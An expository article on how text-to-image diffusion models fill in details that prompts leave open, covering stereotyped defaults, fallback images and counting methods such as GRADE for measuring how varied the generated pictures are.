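# Implicit assumptions in text-to-image models: what they add or leave out by default, and how this is detected and edited

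## How an image generator fills in what the prompt leaves open

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt, which nearly always specifies less than the picture shows. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) gives the example "a pack of roses". This prompt specifies the kind of flower and that there are several, but it leaves open their colour and exact number, the background, whether they are seen from the side or from above, and whether the whole bunch is in the frame. The finished picture has to include some choice for each of these. Stable Diffusion, the freely available model used in the paper, makes the roses red.

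A prompt that leaves details open is underspecified. An implicit assumption is a feature or object that a model regularly adds or leaves out without the prompt stating or implying it. Some implicit assumptions are useful, such as a blue sky. Others are outdated, wrong or socially biased. A user who asks for roses without thinking about their colour may not notice that the model supplied one.

### From noise to picture

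Most of the models that researchers have examined for implicit assumptions are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the text. During training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. If $z_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the noisy image at noise level $t$ is $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$. As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains. A network that predicts the noise well can then run the process in reverse, starting from noise alone.

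Generation begins with the text encoder, a language network usually reused from another project. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and produces a text embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Because the encoder mixes information across words, the embedding of "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" includes some information about the color and differs from the embedding of "roses" in "a pack of roses".

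Next, the program generates a grid of random numbers, called the starting noise. In most of these models the grid is a latent, a small array that represents a compressed image, and working on it takes far less computation than working on pixels. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a user can reproduce a picture by reusing the same seed, prompt and settings, or get a different one by changing only the seed.

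Next, at each denoising step, the network estimates the noise from the current latent, the step number and the text embeddings. An update rule removes part of that noise, and the result goes to the next step. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 28 steps. The noise estimate $\hat\epsilon$ also gives a guess at the finished latent at any point, $(z_t - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$, so a researcher can decode a preview partway through, though early previews are blurred. Many systems use classifier-free guidance, which makes two noise estimates per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference. This brings pictures closer to their prompts and tends to make them more alike. After the last step, a separate decoder network expands the latent into pixels.

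The features of a picture take shape at different times. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the diffusion network's activations (the intermediate numbers inside it) at steps 6, 13 and 21. Between steps 6 and 21, its answers improved a good deal for colour, texture and clothing but little for layout, lighting and viewpoint. For the roses, this suggests that the viewpoint settles before the colour does, although the activations at step 6 may already contain the colour in a form that nobody can yet read out.

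### Cross-attention and self-attention

The text embeddings reach the image through cross-attention, layers in which parts of the image draw information from the words of the prompt. Each layer contains two learned matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Multiplying a word's embedding by $W_K$ gives the word's key, and multiplying it by $W_V$ gives the word's value. The image side contributes a query for each position in the latent, which the layer computes from the current state of that position. The output is

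$$O = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $m$ is the length of a key. In words: the layer compares the query of each image position with the key of each word, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and gives that position the weighted average of the values. Suppose that a position in the middle of a forming petal has scaled match scores of 0, 1, 0 and 3 with "a", "pack", "of" and "roses". The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, so most of what flows into the position is the value of "roses". Keys govern where in the picture a word takes effect, and values govern what it contributes there. Red can arrive by this route without any word for it in the prompt, because the value of "roses" may already carry it.

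Keys and values depend only on the prompt, so they stay the same at every denoising step and for every seed. This is why Orgad and colleagues chose to edit defaults in the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and these matrices make up only 2.2% of the diffusion network's parameters.

Self-attention uses the same formula, but the queries, keys and values all come from the image. Each position draws information from the others, so petals on the left can match petals on the right and the whole bunch can have the same lighting. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) found in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* that unprompted choices show up most clearly in these layers. They generated images from prompts that left an attribute open, then tried to predict from the activations how the model had filled it in. The predictions were better with activations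 taken just after self-attention layers than just after cross-attention layers. This need not conflict with the account of the red roses, since the words may set the odds of each outcome while the exchange among image positions settles which one a particular run produces.

Newer networks combine the two kinds of layer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 models join text tokens and image patches in one sequence and run attention over the whole sequence. Findings about separate cross-attention layers therefore don't apply directly to these models.

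### Where a default can come from

Orgad and colleagues trace implicit assumptions, such as that roses are red, to correlations and biases in the training data, which consist of huge numbers of captioned images from the web. If most pictures with "roses" in the caption show red ones, a network that predicts noise well has to favour red when the caption doesn't mention colour. In theory, a perfectly trained diffusion model would draw each colour as often as it occurs among pictures with the same caption. But guidance pushes the output further towards the typical case, so if most roses in the data are red, nearly all the generated ones may be. Caption-writing habits probably contribute too. People are more likely to mention the colour of a blue rose than of a red one, so captions that say only "rose" mostly describe red ones.

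The way engineers prepared the training images can also affect what the model draws. For instance, if they cropped photographs to fit a fixed shape, the model may draw cars without their rear ends.

Random noise also affects what the model fills in. Given the prompt "a photo of flowers", the model has to infer a colour, a shape and a background from noise, as Zaleska and colleagues put it. The noise changes with every seed, so it cannot produce a default on its own. It determines the outcome for one picture, while the learned weights determine how often the flowers are red across seeds. A single picture is therefore poor evidence of a default. When Orgad and colleagues generated images for "A photo of a CEO" with random seeds, 4% contained female figures, so a single picture could have shown a woman even though the model rarely generated one.

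Some commercial systems rewrite the prompt before any of this happens. *a new top banana* (2026), a post on a Duke University blog, describes OpenAI's GPT Image 2 as breaking down the prompt and planning the layout before it draws anything. This is a second-hand account of a closed system, but if it is right, the choice to make a rose red could come entirely from the planning stage rather than the image network.

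### Tools for judging pictures

Finding a default takes many images, and nobody wants to sort thousands of them by hand. The research relies on a few automatic tools.

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained to give similar lists of numbers to a picture and a caption that fits it. The similarity measures how well an image and a text match, so CLIP can classify an image by picking the closer of two captions. Orgad and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP to label each one as closer to, for example, "a dog" or "a green dog". In unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, CLIP labeled 98% of the images as showing the unusual attribute when the prompt named it, but only 10.5% when the prompt left it out. The 98% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had already dropped 43 of their 147 prompt pairs that the unedited model drew poorly. Early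 versions of Stable Diffusion also use CLIP's text network as their text encoder, so CLIP and the image generator may make some of the same mistakes.

A visual question-answering model takes an image and a question in ordinary language, such as "What color is the capital letter A?", and returns an answer, such as "Dark green". Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels, it can return a value the researcher did not anticipate.

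The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the quality of a set of generated images. An image-recognition network processes the generated images and a set of real ones, and FID is the distance between the two groups of results, so lower is better. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same reference images. Orgad and colleagues measured 12.67 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while Zaleska and colleagues measured 120.06 for the closely related version 1.5 against FFHQ, a collection of portraits. Because the reference images differ, these scores are very little evidence of which version generates better images.

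LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation) is a small add-on to a network's weights. It freezes an existing weight matrix, trains two much narrower matrices, and adds their product to the original. This takes far fewer computing resources than retraining the whole network.

### The models, and which of them lead

This research often uses Stable Diffusion because anyone can download its weights, which lets researchers read and change its activations. Version 1.4 came out in August 2022. SDXL is a larger version. The release dates of Stable Diffusion's successors and of FLUX.1 appear below, with their ranks on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks 165 models by people's votes in blind comparisons.

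| Model | Released | Elo score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 455 | 165 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 548 | 162 |
| SDXL 1.0 | July 2023 | 677 | 161 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | June 2024 | 720 | 155 |
| FLUX.1 dev | August 2024 | 841 | 129 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | October 2024 | 759 | 150 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | October 2024 | 839 | 130 |
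| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1195 | 1 |

OpenAI's models led in autumn 2026. The company launched its 2.5 generation on 8 September (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026), and the two variants, Sunburst and Flare, hold the first two places at Artificial Analysis. They also held the top two places on Arena's leaderboard on 7 October, according to *GPT-Image-3要来了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. OpenAI announced the next generation on 4 November in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which put the use of its image tools at 4 billion pictures a week. The nearest competitors at Artificial Analysis are SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, and Google's Nano Banana 2 is sixth. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's leaderboard at 11th in the last week of November, the highest position of any Chinese model there, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜*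 (2026).

It is hard to tell from outside how far the step-by-step account above applies to the leading models. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the Nano Banana models as built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose AI model. HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, a Chinese model that ranked second at Artificial Analysis in June 2026, uses a single network instead of the usual separate text encoder, image compressor and diffusion model, according to 快科技, in *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026). Research on the inner workings of image generators still uses older, open models. Even Yamamoto and colleagues, in November 2026, used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which ranks 150th on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

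## What counts as an implicit assumption

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) sorts the details that prompts leave open into several kinds. Writers seldom mention the lighting, the texture of a carpet or that people are wearing clothes. They write "a toy" without saying which toy. "A man counting money in a car" doesn't specify the country, which affects the look of the banknotes and the position of the steering wheel. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a cutting tool but doesn't name one. Prompts rarely specify the visual style either. These omissions differ from ambiguity, where a prompt has more than one reading. The bat in "The man picked up the bat" could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, whereas "a man with a toy" has one reading with details missing.

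When a prompt leaves details unspecified, an image model fills them in. Orgad and colleagues introduced the phrase "implicit assumptions" for the way it does this. They observed that a model that draws red roses by default will still draw blue ones if the prompt specifies that colour. The phrase is a metaphor for a regularity in the pictures and doesn't imply that the model has beliefs about roses.

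### Three conditions

Take a prompt $p$, a visible feature such as colour, and a list of values that the feature could have. Let $\Pr(v \mid p)$ be the share of pictures that show the value $v$ when the model runs on $p$ with many random seeds. Then $v$ is an implicit assumption of the model for that prompt if:

1. $p$ neither states nor implies $v$, so a picture with some other value $v'$ would fit the prompt equally well;
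2. the model can draw $v'$ when the prompt asks for it;
3. $\Pr(v \mid p)$ is high.

An object's absence can also be a value, so the definition covers things that a model regularly leaves out. The minimum share is a matter of convention, and one published method uses 80%. Anyone can measure ability and regularity by generating pictures, and *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) scores them separately. Deciding whether the prompt leaves the feature open takes judgement, because it depends on how people read the prompt.

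The hardest part of defining an implicit assumption is deciding what a prompt implies. *WISE* (2025), a test of world knowledge in image generators, includes the prompts "candle in space" and "close-up of summer maple leaf". A candle can't burn without oxygen and maple leaves are normally green in summer, so a lit candle or a red leaf is a mistake, even though the prompts don't mention flame or colour. Models often miss such implications. In *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025), images from two versions of FLUX.1 showed what the prompt implied at most 24% of the time on average.

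*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) instructs a language model to sort details using two checks. The first is whether the prompt's words already name the detail, counting synonyms and defining parts, so "a kettle with a scorched base" names the burn marks. The second is whether someone could work the detail out from the prompt alone. If neither is true, the detail is open. The prompts in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) leave details open on purpose, because the researchers told a language model to omit features such as age, hair colour, the number of people and the time of day.

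### Failed requests and missing abilities

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks for an oval clock and a picture that shows a triangular one. This is a failure to follow the prompt, not an implicit assumption, because the prompt specified the shape.

It is harder to decide whether a strong default counts as an implicit assumption when the model also struggles to draw anything else. Clocks are a good example. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10, and Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image generators for three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. When it gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, two thirds of the images from 20 current models still had at least one wrong clock. Adding a drawing of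 a clock face as a reference raised the share of fully correct images to three quarters. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found that 48% of FLUX.2's clocks showed 10:10 even though the requested time varied.

So these models can draw times other than 10:10, but often not from a written request. The written request seems the right test because the definition is about prompts, and by that test 10:10 is partly an assumption and partly an inability. The difference matters in practice because Orgad and colleagues' editing method relies on a prompt that already produces the wanted result, and they did not design it to teach a model anything new.

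### Stereotypes

A social stereotype counts as an implicit assumption if a model regularly draws it when the prompt doesn't specify the relevant attribute. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 1,831 sets of three prompts. Each set describes one scene without the attribute, then with the stereotypical attribute, then with its opposite. When the prompt left the attribute out, Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. The researchers started with 4,705 candidate scenes and kept only those where the model already leaned towards the stereotype, so these figures don't describe prompts in general.

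The same experiment shows that the ability to draw the opposite of a stereotype on request comes in degrees. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's images for the open prompt showed the stereotype, asking for the stereotype worked 97% of the time and asking for the opposite worked 54% of the time. In 31% of the images that should have shown the opposite, the model drew the stereotype anyway. The gap between 97% and 54% is large, even though three images are a small sample. A stereotype that the model drew only half the time would still appear in all three images in one scene out of eight. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled image, so for that prompt the default has become a failure to follow instructions.

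A model can follow instructions well and still have defaults. Of the four models that Dai and colleagues compared, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched the open prompts most often (99.6% of images) and also had the highest stereotype score, 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. All four drew a white couple for a prompt about a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony.

Some stereotypes fall outside the definition because a picture can't show them reliably. For nationality, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, in more than 70% of the images for open prompts, the automatic judge found neither attribute. A low count for these attributes is therefore not evidence that the model is neutral.

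### Pictures for words the model does not know

An image generator returns a picture even for a word that was missing from its training data. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, 2026) studied what the commercial system Midjourney draws in such cases. They found that unrelated prompts can produce nearly the same picture, which they call a "default image". "Fallback picture" is a clearer name here, since drawing roses as red when the prompt gives no colour is also a default.

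The researchers wrote 130 prompts that a person might plausibly type but that Midjourney would probably not recognise. The prompts were 20 unusual names ("Shelan Creswell"), 20 corrupted words ("Greagoft"), 20 web addresses, 20 Finnish words, 20 Tagalog words, 20 syllables or abbreviations, and 10 "glitch tokens", strings known to cause odd behaviour in language models. They checked the prompts against a public index of 5.8 billion captioned images, looking for ones that were rare or absent. They ran each prompt once in Midjourney 6.1, always with the same seed, which gave 520 pictures. Two of the researchers sorted these by eye and found ten recurring images. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

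Five smaller experiments tested how stable the fallback pictures are:

- **Seed:** a new seed gave the same prompt a different fallback picture, with some motifs in common.
- **Style:** "kinkku", Finnish for ham, kept its fallback motif when the researchers added "in the style of cubism" or "oil on canvas".
- **Longer prompts:** familiar words elsewhere in the prompt took over, and the fallback picture disappeared.
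- **Combinations:** two trigger words together still worked, but all 20 from one set rarely did.
- **Version:** Midjourney 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar pictures, while 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones with similar motifs.

The result for seeds affects how to interpret the ten images. With a fixed seed, every run starts from the same noise. If the prompt contributes almost nothing, that noise largely determines the picture, so the pictures should be similar. The results from the hand-made prompts are therefore good evidence that the words had little effect on Midjourney's output, but weaker evidence that it defaults to a small set of pictures.

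To test whether this also happens in ordinary use, the researchers collected prompts and images from four of Midjourney's Discord channels. After removing duplicates and prompts longer than 25 characters, they had 189,432 prompts and 757,728 images from July 2022 to March 2025. They used CLIP to group images that looked alike, then discarded every group in which at least half the prompts shared a word or in which the prompts were close in meaning. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, just under 5% of all the images.

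Simonen and colleagues warn against treating that figure as the overall rate on Midjourney, since it covers only short prompts and depends on their thresholds. It may also be too high, because fewer than half of the prompts were in English and the model that compared their meanings was trained mainly on English. Some groups may therefore show one thing that users named in several languages. None of the ten images from the first experiment appeared in this larger set, which the researchers expected because ordinary users' seeds vary.

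They also asked 48 people to rate how well four images matched their prompts, from 1 (strongly dissatisfied) to 7. For two of the images, they secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word before generating. Replacing "raven" in a prompt about a woman with a raven on her head made little visible difference, and the image scored 4.9, slightly above the 4.6 for an image from an unaltered prompt. Replacing "leaves and flowers" in another prompt lowered the score to 2.6, and an image from a wholly unknown prompt scored 2.4. People seem to mind noticeable mismatches. But with one image per condition, the ratings may partly reflect how much people liked the particular images.

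Changing a word in the prompt helps distinguish an implicit assumption from a fallback picture. Replacing "roses" with "tulips" changes the flower, while replacing one nonsense word with another may change very little. The Tagalog words for child, dog and fire produced overlapping sets of fallback pictures. When the Tagalog word for dog produces a woman among clouds, the request has failed, so the picture doesn't show how the model draws dogs. The cause of these fallback pictures is uncertain because Midjourney is a closed system and may rewrite prompts before it draws anything.

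### The proposal to call them hallucinations

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose a different name and a broader category. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In language models, "hallucination" means content that comes from the model's prior knowledge or biases instead of from the input.
2. Tests of image generators mostly check whether the requested things appear, and so ignore whatever else the model adds.
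3. Image generators do add things: objects, attributes of objects, and relations between them.
4. These additions come from the model's biases, and they reduce the user's control and the variety of the pictures.
5. Image generators therefore hallucinate when they add such things, and tests should measure this as well.

The formal definitions of attribute and object hallucination are much broader than the examples, though the examples are persuasive. "A wedding cake" may always give a tall, white, tiered cake, and "a doctor" may always give a man in a white coat. "A horse" may always come with a rider, and "a woman and a laptop" may always show her typing. Under the definitions, if a prompt $P$ names an object without giving its attributes, any attribute in the image that $P$ does not imply is an attribute hallucination. If $P$ specifies a set of objects $O$ and the image contains a non-empty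 set $O'$ with $O' \cap O = \emptyset$, then $O'$ is an object hallucination.

The prompt "a wedding cake" implies that the cake has a colour but not which one, while a colour photograph has to show a particular colour. The definition therefore counts any colour in the image as a hallucination, whether pink or white. A model that drew only white cakes would score 100%, as would one that drew cakes in every colour, so the measure could not detect the bias that Kasaei and Rohban want to expose. A longer prompt doesn't help, since "a white wedding cake" still leaves the texture of the icing open. The definition for objects has the same problem, because a table under the cake is an unrequested object.

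Pictures can also leave some details open. Hutchinson and colleagues use the name "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out" for an approach in which the picture is as vague as the prompt. A generator could blur the background, turn a figure away from the viewer or draw people as stick figures. A line drawing of a cake can leave the cake's colour open, but it still fixes the visual style, which the prompt also left open, and few people who ask for a wedding cake want a blurred picture. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that vagueness in words is often impossible to translate into vagueness in a picture. Their alternative is "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", in which the system returns several pictures that cover the range of readings.

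That alternative suggests a better repair, which is to look at many pictures instead of one. Kasaei and Rohban's examples already use the words "always" and "consistently", which are missing from their definitions. If the definitions included frequency, a model would have a default if it always drew white cakes, but not if it varied their colour. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to compare slow image generators with faster replacements. A slow model and its replacement may both draw plausible cars but favour different colours, and this difference appears only over repeated samples. Naming the colour in the prompt shrank the difference by 74% to 90% in the five replacements tested this way, which supports the view that the difference lay mainly in what the prompt had left open.

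Frequency solves the problem of the coloured cake, but it isn't enough on its own:

- It depends on the list of values. Nearly every cake is "not purple", and every cake has "some colour", so researchers need to fix a sensible list in advance. Yin and colleagues used 11 colour names.
- It doesn't separate assumptions from what the prompt implies. Nearly all pictures of horses include a head, and nobody would call that an assumption.
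- It leaves out one-off additions. If one bowl of apples in fifty also contains oranges, the user may be annoyed, but the model has no default.

If frequency is taken into account and "implied" is read sensibly, the proposal comes close to the definition above, except that it doesn't require the model to be able to draw the alternative. That leaves little reason to prefer the word "hallucination". Other researchers use it for nearly the opposite. In *InfiHall-Bench*, Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use it for content that contradicts or omits something the prompt explicitly requires. Chen and colleagues also include contradictions of established world knowledge. A white wedding cake contradicts neither the prompt nor the facts. Kasaei and Rohban are right that tests of prompt-following miss these additions, but "hallucination" wrongly suggests that all of them, even a blue sky, are errors.

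### Hard cases

If a model nearly always draws a blue sky for the prompt "a farmhouse", that is an implicit assumption, even though few people would complain about it. The prompt leaves open whether the sky is blue, grey, or orange at dusk, and the model can draw any of these on request. A blue sky is not an implicit assumption for "a farmhouse under a cloudless sky at noon", because that prompt implies it.

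A model that always draws a wedding cake as white and tiered is making an assumption, because the phrase "wedding cake" leaves the colour and the tiers open. A one-tier chocolate cake at a wedding is still a wedding cake, and at some Danish weddings the cake is a horn of baked almond rings. A default like this can seem like part of a word's meaning to people who share the custom behind it.

If a model draws a fork for the prompt "a plate of noodles", it has added something the prompt doesn't imply. "A woman eating noodles" does imply some way of eating them, but leaves the choice of utensil open. The ability condition is hard to apply here because the alternative is an absence, and image generators handle negation badly. In a comparison by Qiao and colleagues, negation was the lowest-scoring of ten skills for all six models. If a prompt for a plate "without a fork" still produces a fork,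 the model may just have trouble with "without". A fairer test is to ask for chopsticks, or for a plate on a bare table.

If a prompt asks for a close-up of a horse, cropping out the legs follows from the request. If it only says "a horse", the framing is open, and a model that regularly crops out the legs is making an assumption about framing, provided that it can draw the whole animal when prompted to. If the whole body is in the frame but a leg is missing, the model has drawn the horse's anatomy incorrectly. A count of missing parts therefore has to take into account both the prompt and the edge of the frame.

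### Useful, outdated, wrong or harmful, and to whom

The three conditions don't determine whether a default is good or bad, because that depends on who is affected. Defaulting to red roses saves most users from having to type "red", but a designer who wants varied flowers has to notice the default and write a prompt that overrides it. The developer of a game set in a world with blue roses, an example from Orgad and colleagues, would want to change the default for every player.

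Some defaults were once accurate but are now outdated, such as a celebrity's former hairstyle, an example Orgad and colleagues mention. The person who typed the prompt may know that the hairstyle has changed, but other people who see the picture may not.

A default is wrong when it gives a false idea of what things are like. Clocks at 10:10 hardly matter in an advertisement but are useless in a worksheet for children learning to tell the time. Mistakes can also be dangerous. Hutchinson and colleagues generated pictures of "a non-venomous Australian spider" and pointed out that someone might rely on such a picture for safety.

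Harmful defaults often affect people who didn't write the prompt. A user who wants a picture of a CEO may be content with a man, while women who see hundreds of such pictures are harmed. The harm can also come from the pairing of prompt and picture. Hutchinson and colleagues note that neither the words "an angry person" nor a portrait of a black woman is offensive alone, but a system that generates that portrait from those words may reproduce a racist stereotype.

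Defaults that look harmless can cause problems for people who train other systems on generated pictures. Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers on the output of faster generators meant to replace a slower model. When they selected pictures before training to match the slower model's mix of colours, accuracy on a balanced test rose by 4.3 percentage points, and by 7.5 points for the group with the worst results. They treat the slower model's mix as the behaviour a replacement is supposed to preserve, not as correct or fair.

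## Finding defaults by counting over many images

A default is a matter of frequency, so finding one requires generating many images from the same prompt and counting how often each value appears.

### How many pictures are enough

Suppose someone generates 20 pictures of a cookie from 20 random seeds, and all 20 cookies are round. If the model's true rate of round cookies is $r$, the chance of this result is $r^{20}$. The 95% lower bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

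$$r^{20} = 0.05, \qquad r = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

If a model draws round cookies less than about 86% of the time, it has a less than 5% chance of drawing 20 in a row. Twenty round cookies in a row therefore give a lower bound of about 86% on the true rate. The same calculation for a single round cookie gives a lower bound of 5%, which rules out almost nothing. The bound rises to 37% after three in a row and to just above 80% after fourteen.

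The calculation assumes a fresh seed for every picture. Its result holds only for the exact prompt, because small changes in wording can matter. *GeoDiv* (2026), which measures how varied a model's pictures of different countries are, tested rewordings such as "located in" for "in" and found that some models were more sensitive to the wording than others.

Measuring the whole spread of values takes more images than confirming one strong default. In the *GeoDiv* tests, the most and least varied sources of images stayed the same at every sample size of 50 or more, while the ranking of countries became stable at about 100 images.

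Comparing two models is harder still, because chance alone makes two samples differ. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the share of pictures in one set whose labels would have to change for the two sets to match. Yin and colleagues simulated pairs of models with identical label probabilities and drew 64 labels from each. The true distance was zero, but the measured distance averaged about 0.20. They therefore subtract the difference expected by chance, and use 32 pictures per prompt only for a first screening.

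Dai and colleagues selected their stereotyped scenes using three pictures per prompt. In a follow-up test, they generated three new pictures for each of 300 selected scenes and 300 rejected ones. The new pictures leaned towards the stereotype in 61% of the selected scenes and 9% of the rejected ones. The selection clearly captured a real difference between the two groups, but three pictures are too few to judge any single scene reliably.

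### GRADE: turning pictures into a score

The 80% threshold for a default comes from Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, who automated the count with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can also answer questions about images. For cookies, the procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes six prompts that mention a cookie but leave its features open. Three use common settings, such as "a cookie during Christmas festivities", and three use odd ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater".
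2. The image model generates 100 pictures for each prompt.
3. GPT-4o proposes features on which cookies can differ, writes a question for each ("What is the shape of the cookie?") and lists plausible answers.
4. GPT-4o answers the questions for every picture and matches each answer to the list. Pictures that match nothing on the list drop out of the count.
5. A formula converts the share of each answer into a score between 0 and 1.

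The odd settings test how strongly the model associates a feature with an object. A cookie in a volcano could have any shape, so if it is still round, the roundness probably comes from the word "cookie" and not from the scene.

The score is normalised entropy. If the list has $n$ values and $p_v$ is the share of pictures that show value $v$, then

$$\hat{H} = \frac{-\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v}{\log_2 n}$$

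The numerator is Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how hard it is to predict the value in the next picture. The denominator is the largest entropy possible with $n$ values. A score of 0 means every picture shows the same value, and a score of 1 means all the values are equally common.

In one of the examples in *GRADE*, 98% of the cookies are round. Suppose that the list has five shapes and that the other 2% are all square. The entropy is

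$$-0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 \text{ bits}$$

Dividing by $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ gives a score of 0.06. If the remaining 2% were spread evenly over the other four shapes, the score would be 0.08.

Entropy as a measure of defaults depends on the length of the list of possible values. With only two shapes on the list, the same cookies would score 0.14. Entropy also ignores which value is the common one, so a model that switched from 98% round cookies to 98% square ones would get the same score. Yin and colleagues found that entropy can miss such changes in practice when they compared slow image generators with faster replacements. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, entropy barely changed, although at least 30% of the pictures would have had to change value for the two sets to match.

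A score of 1 is not always desirable. GPT-4o's list of bear species contains polar, black, sloth, grizzly, sun and panda bears, and a model would score 1 only if it drew sloth bears as often as grizzlies.

The 80% threshold avoids some of this because it depends on the share of the most common value, not on the length of the list. Rassin and colleagues say that a model has a default behaviour when one value appears in at least 80% of the pictures. A model can meet this threshold and still have a high score. If a suitcase is closed in 80% of pictures and open in 20%, the model has a default, but its score for that question is 0.72, higher than the average score of any model in the study. Sampling error can also move a measured share across the threshold. With 100 pictures, a measured share of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and with 600 pictures about three.

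These counts are reliable only if GPT-4o reads the images correctly. Rassin and colleagues showed 1,000 images to crowd workers, three per image, and GPT-4o's answer matched the majority in 90.2% of cases. For the shape of cakes, it matched in 92.8% of 1,800 images, but the rate was 88% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 99.5% for SDXL-Turbo, so its accuracy depends on which model generated the images. Random errors make the images look more varied than they are, while errors towards the typical answer make them look less varied. GPT-4o might well make the second kind of error if, for example, it is biased towards answering that cookies are round.

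The lists of answers were rarely incomplete. No listed answer applied in 115 of the 1,000 images, but the image model had left out the requested object in 92 of these, and the right answer was missing from the list in only three.

### What the count found in twelve models

Rassin and colleagues ran the procedure on 100 everyday concepts with 405 questions, and each of 12 models generated 60,000 pictures. The table shows nine of these models. The pooled figures combine all six prompts for a concept, and the other figures treat each prompt separately. DeepFloyd is another family of open models, released by Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

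| Model | Score, pooled | Score, single prompt | Defaults, pooled | Defaults, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd-M | 0.64 | 0.49 | 39% | 54% |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.61 | 0.46 | 40% | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 39% | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 | 44% | 57% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.36 | 50% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 56% | 69% |
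| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.48 | 0.36 | 55% | 67% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.47 | 0.32 | 56% | 70% |

The highest pooled score was 0.64, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 also reached. Between 39% and 56% of the pooled counts showed a default, depending on the model, and between 76% and 90% of the concepts had at least one. SDXL drew detectives as men in 99.6% of pictures. Every tie from Stable Diffusion 3 was a necktie rather than a bow tie, and every clock from FLUX.1 schnell was analogue.

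Counting images one prompt at a time shows more defaults than pooling them across prompts, because each setting can have its own default. If a model drew only tree-shaped cookies for a Christmas prompt and only round ones for a bakery prompt, each prompt would have a default, but a pooled count would show an even split between the two shapes.

The percentages can include defaults that few people would want changed. The questions include whether a cake has been eaten and whether a mirror has a frame, so a model that regularly draws whole cakes counts as having a default. The 56% figure for FLUX.1 dev therefore doesn't mean that its images disappoint users on more than half of all features.

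Larger models tended to be less varied, with a correlation of −0.7 between size and pooled score across the 12 models. Rassin and colleagues do not call this causal, because the sample is small and the models also differ in training data and design. Their results suggest that size is at most a partial explanation, since SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL built on the same network, scores 0.52 while SDXL scores 0.59.

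The score was more closely related to how well the models followed the prompt. Models that more often produced pictures with no valid answer, usually because the requested object was missing, also produced more varied pictures (a correlation of 0.8). This fits a trade-off in which training a model to follow prompts more reliably also makes its pictures more typical, but a correlation across so few models can't establish that.

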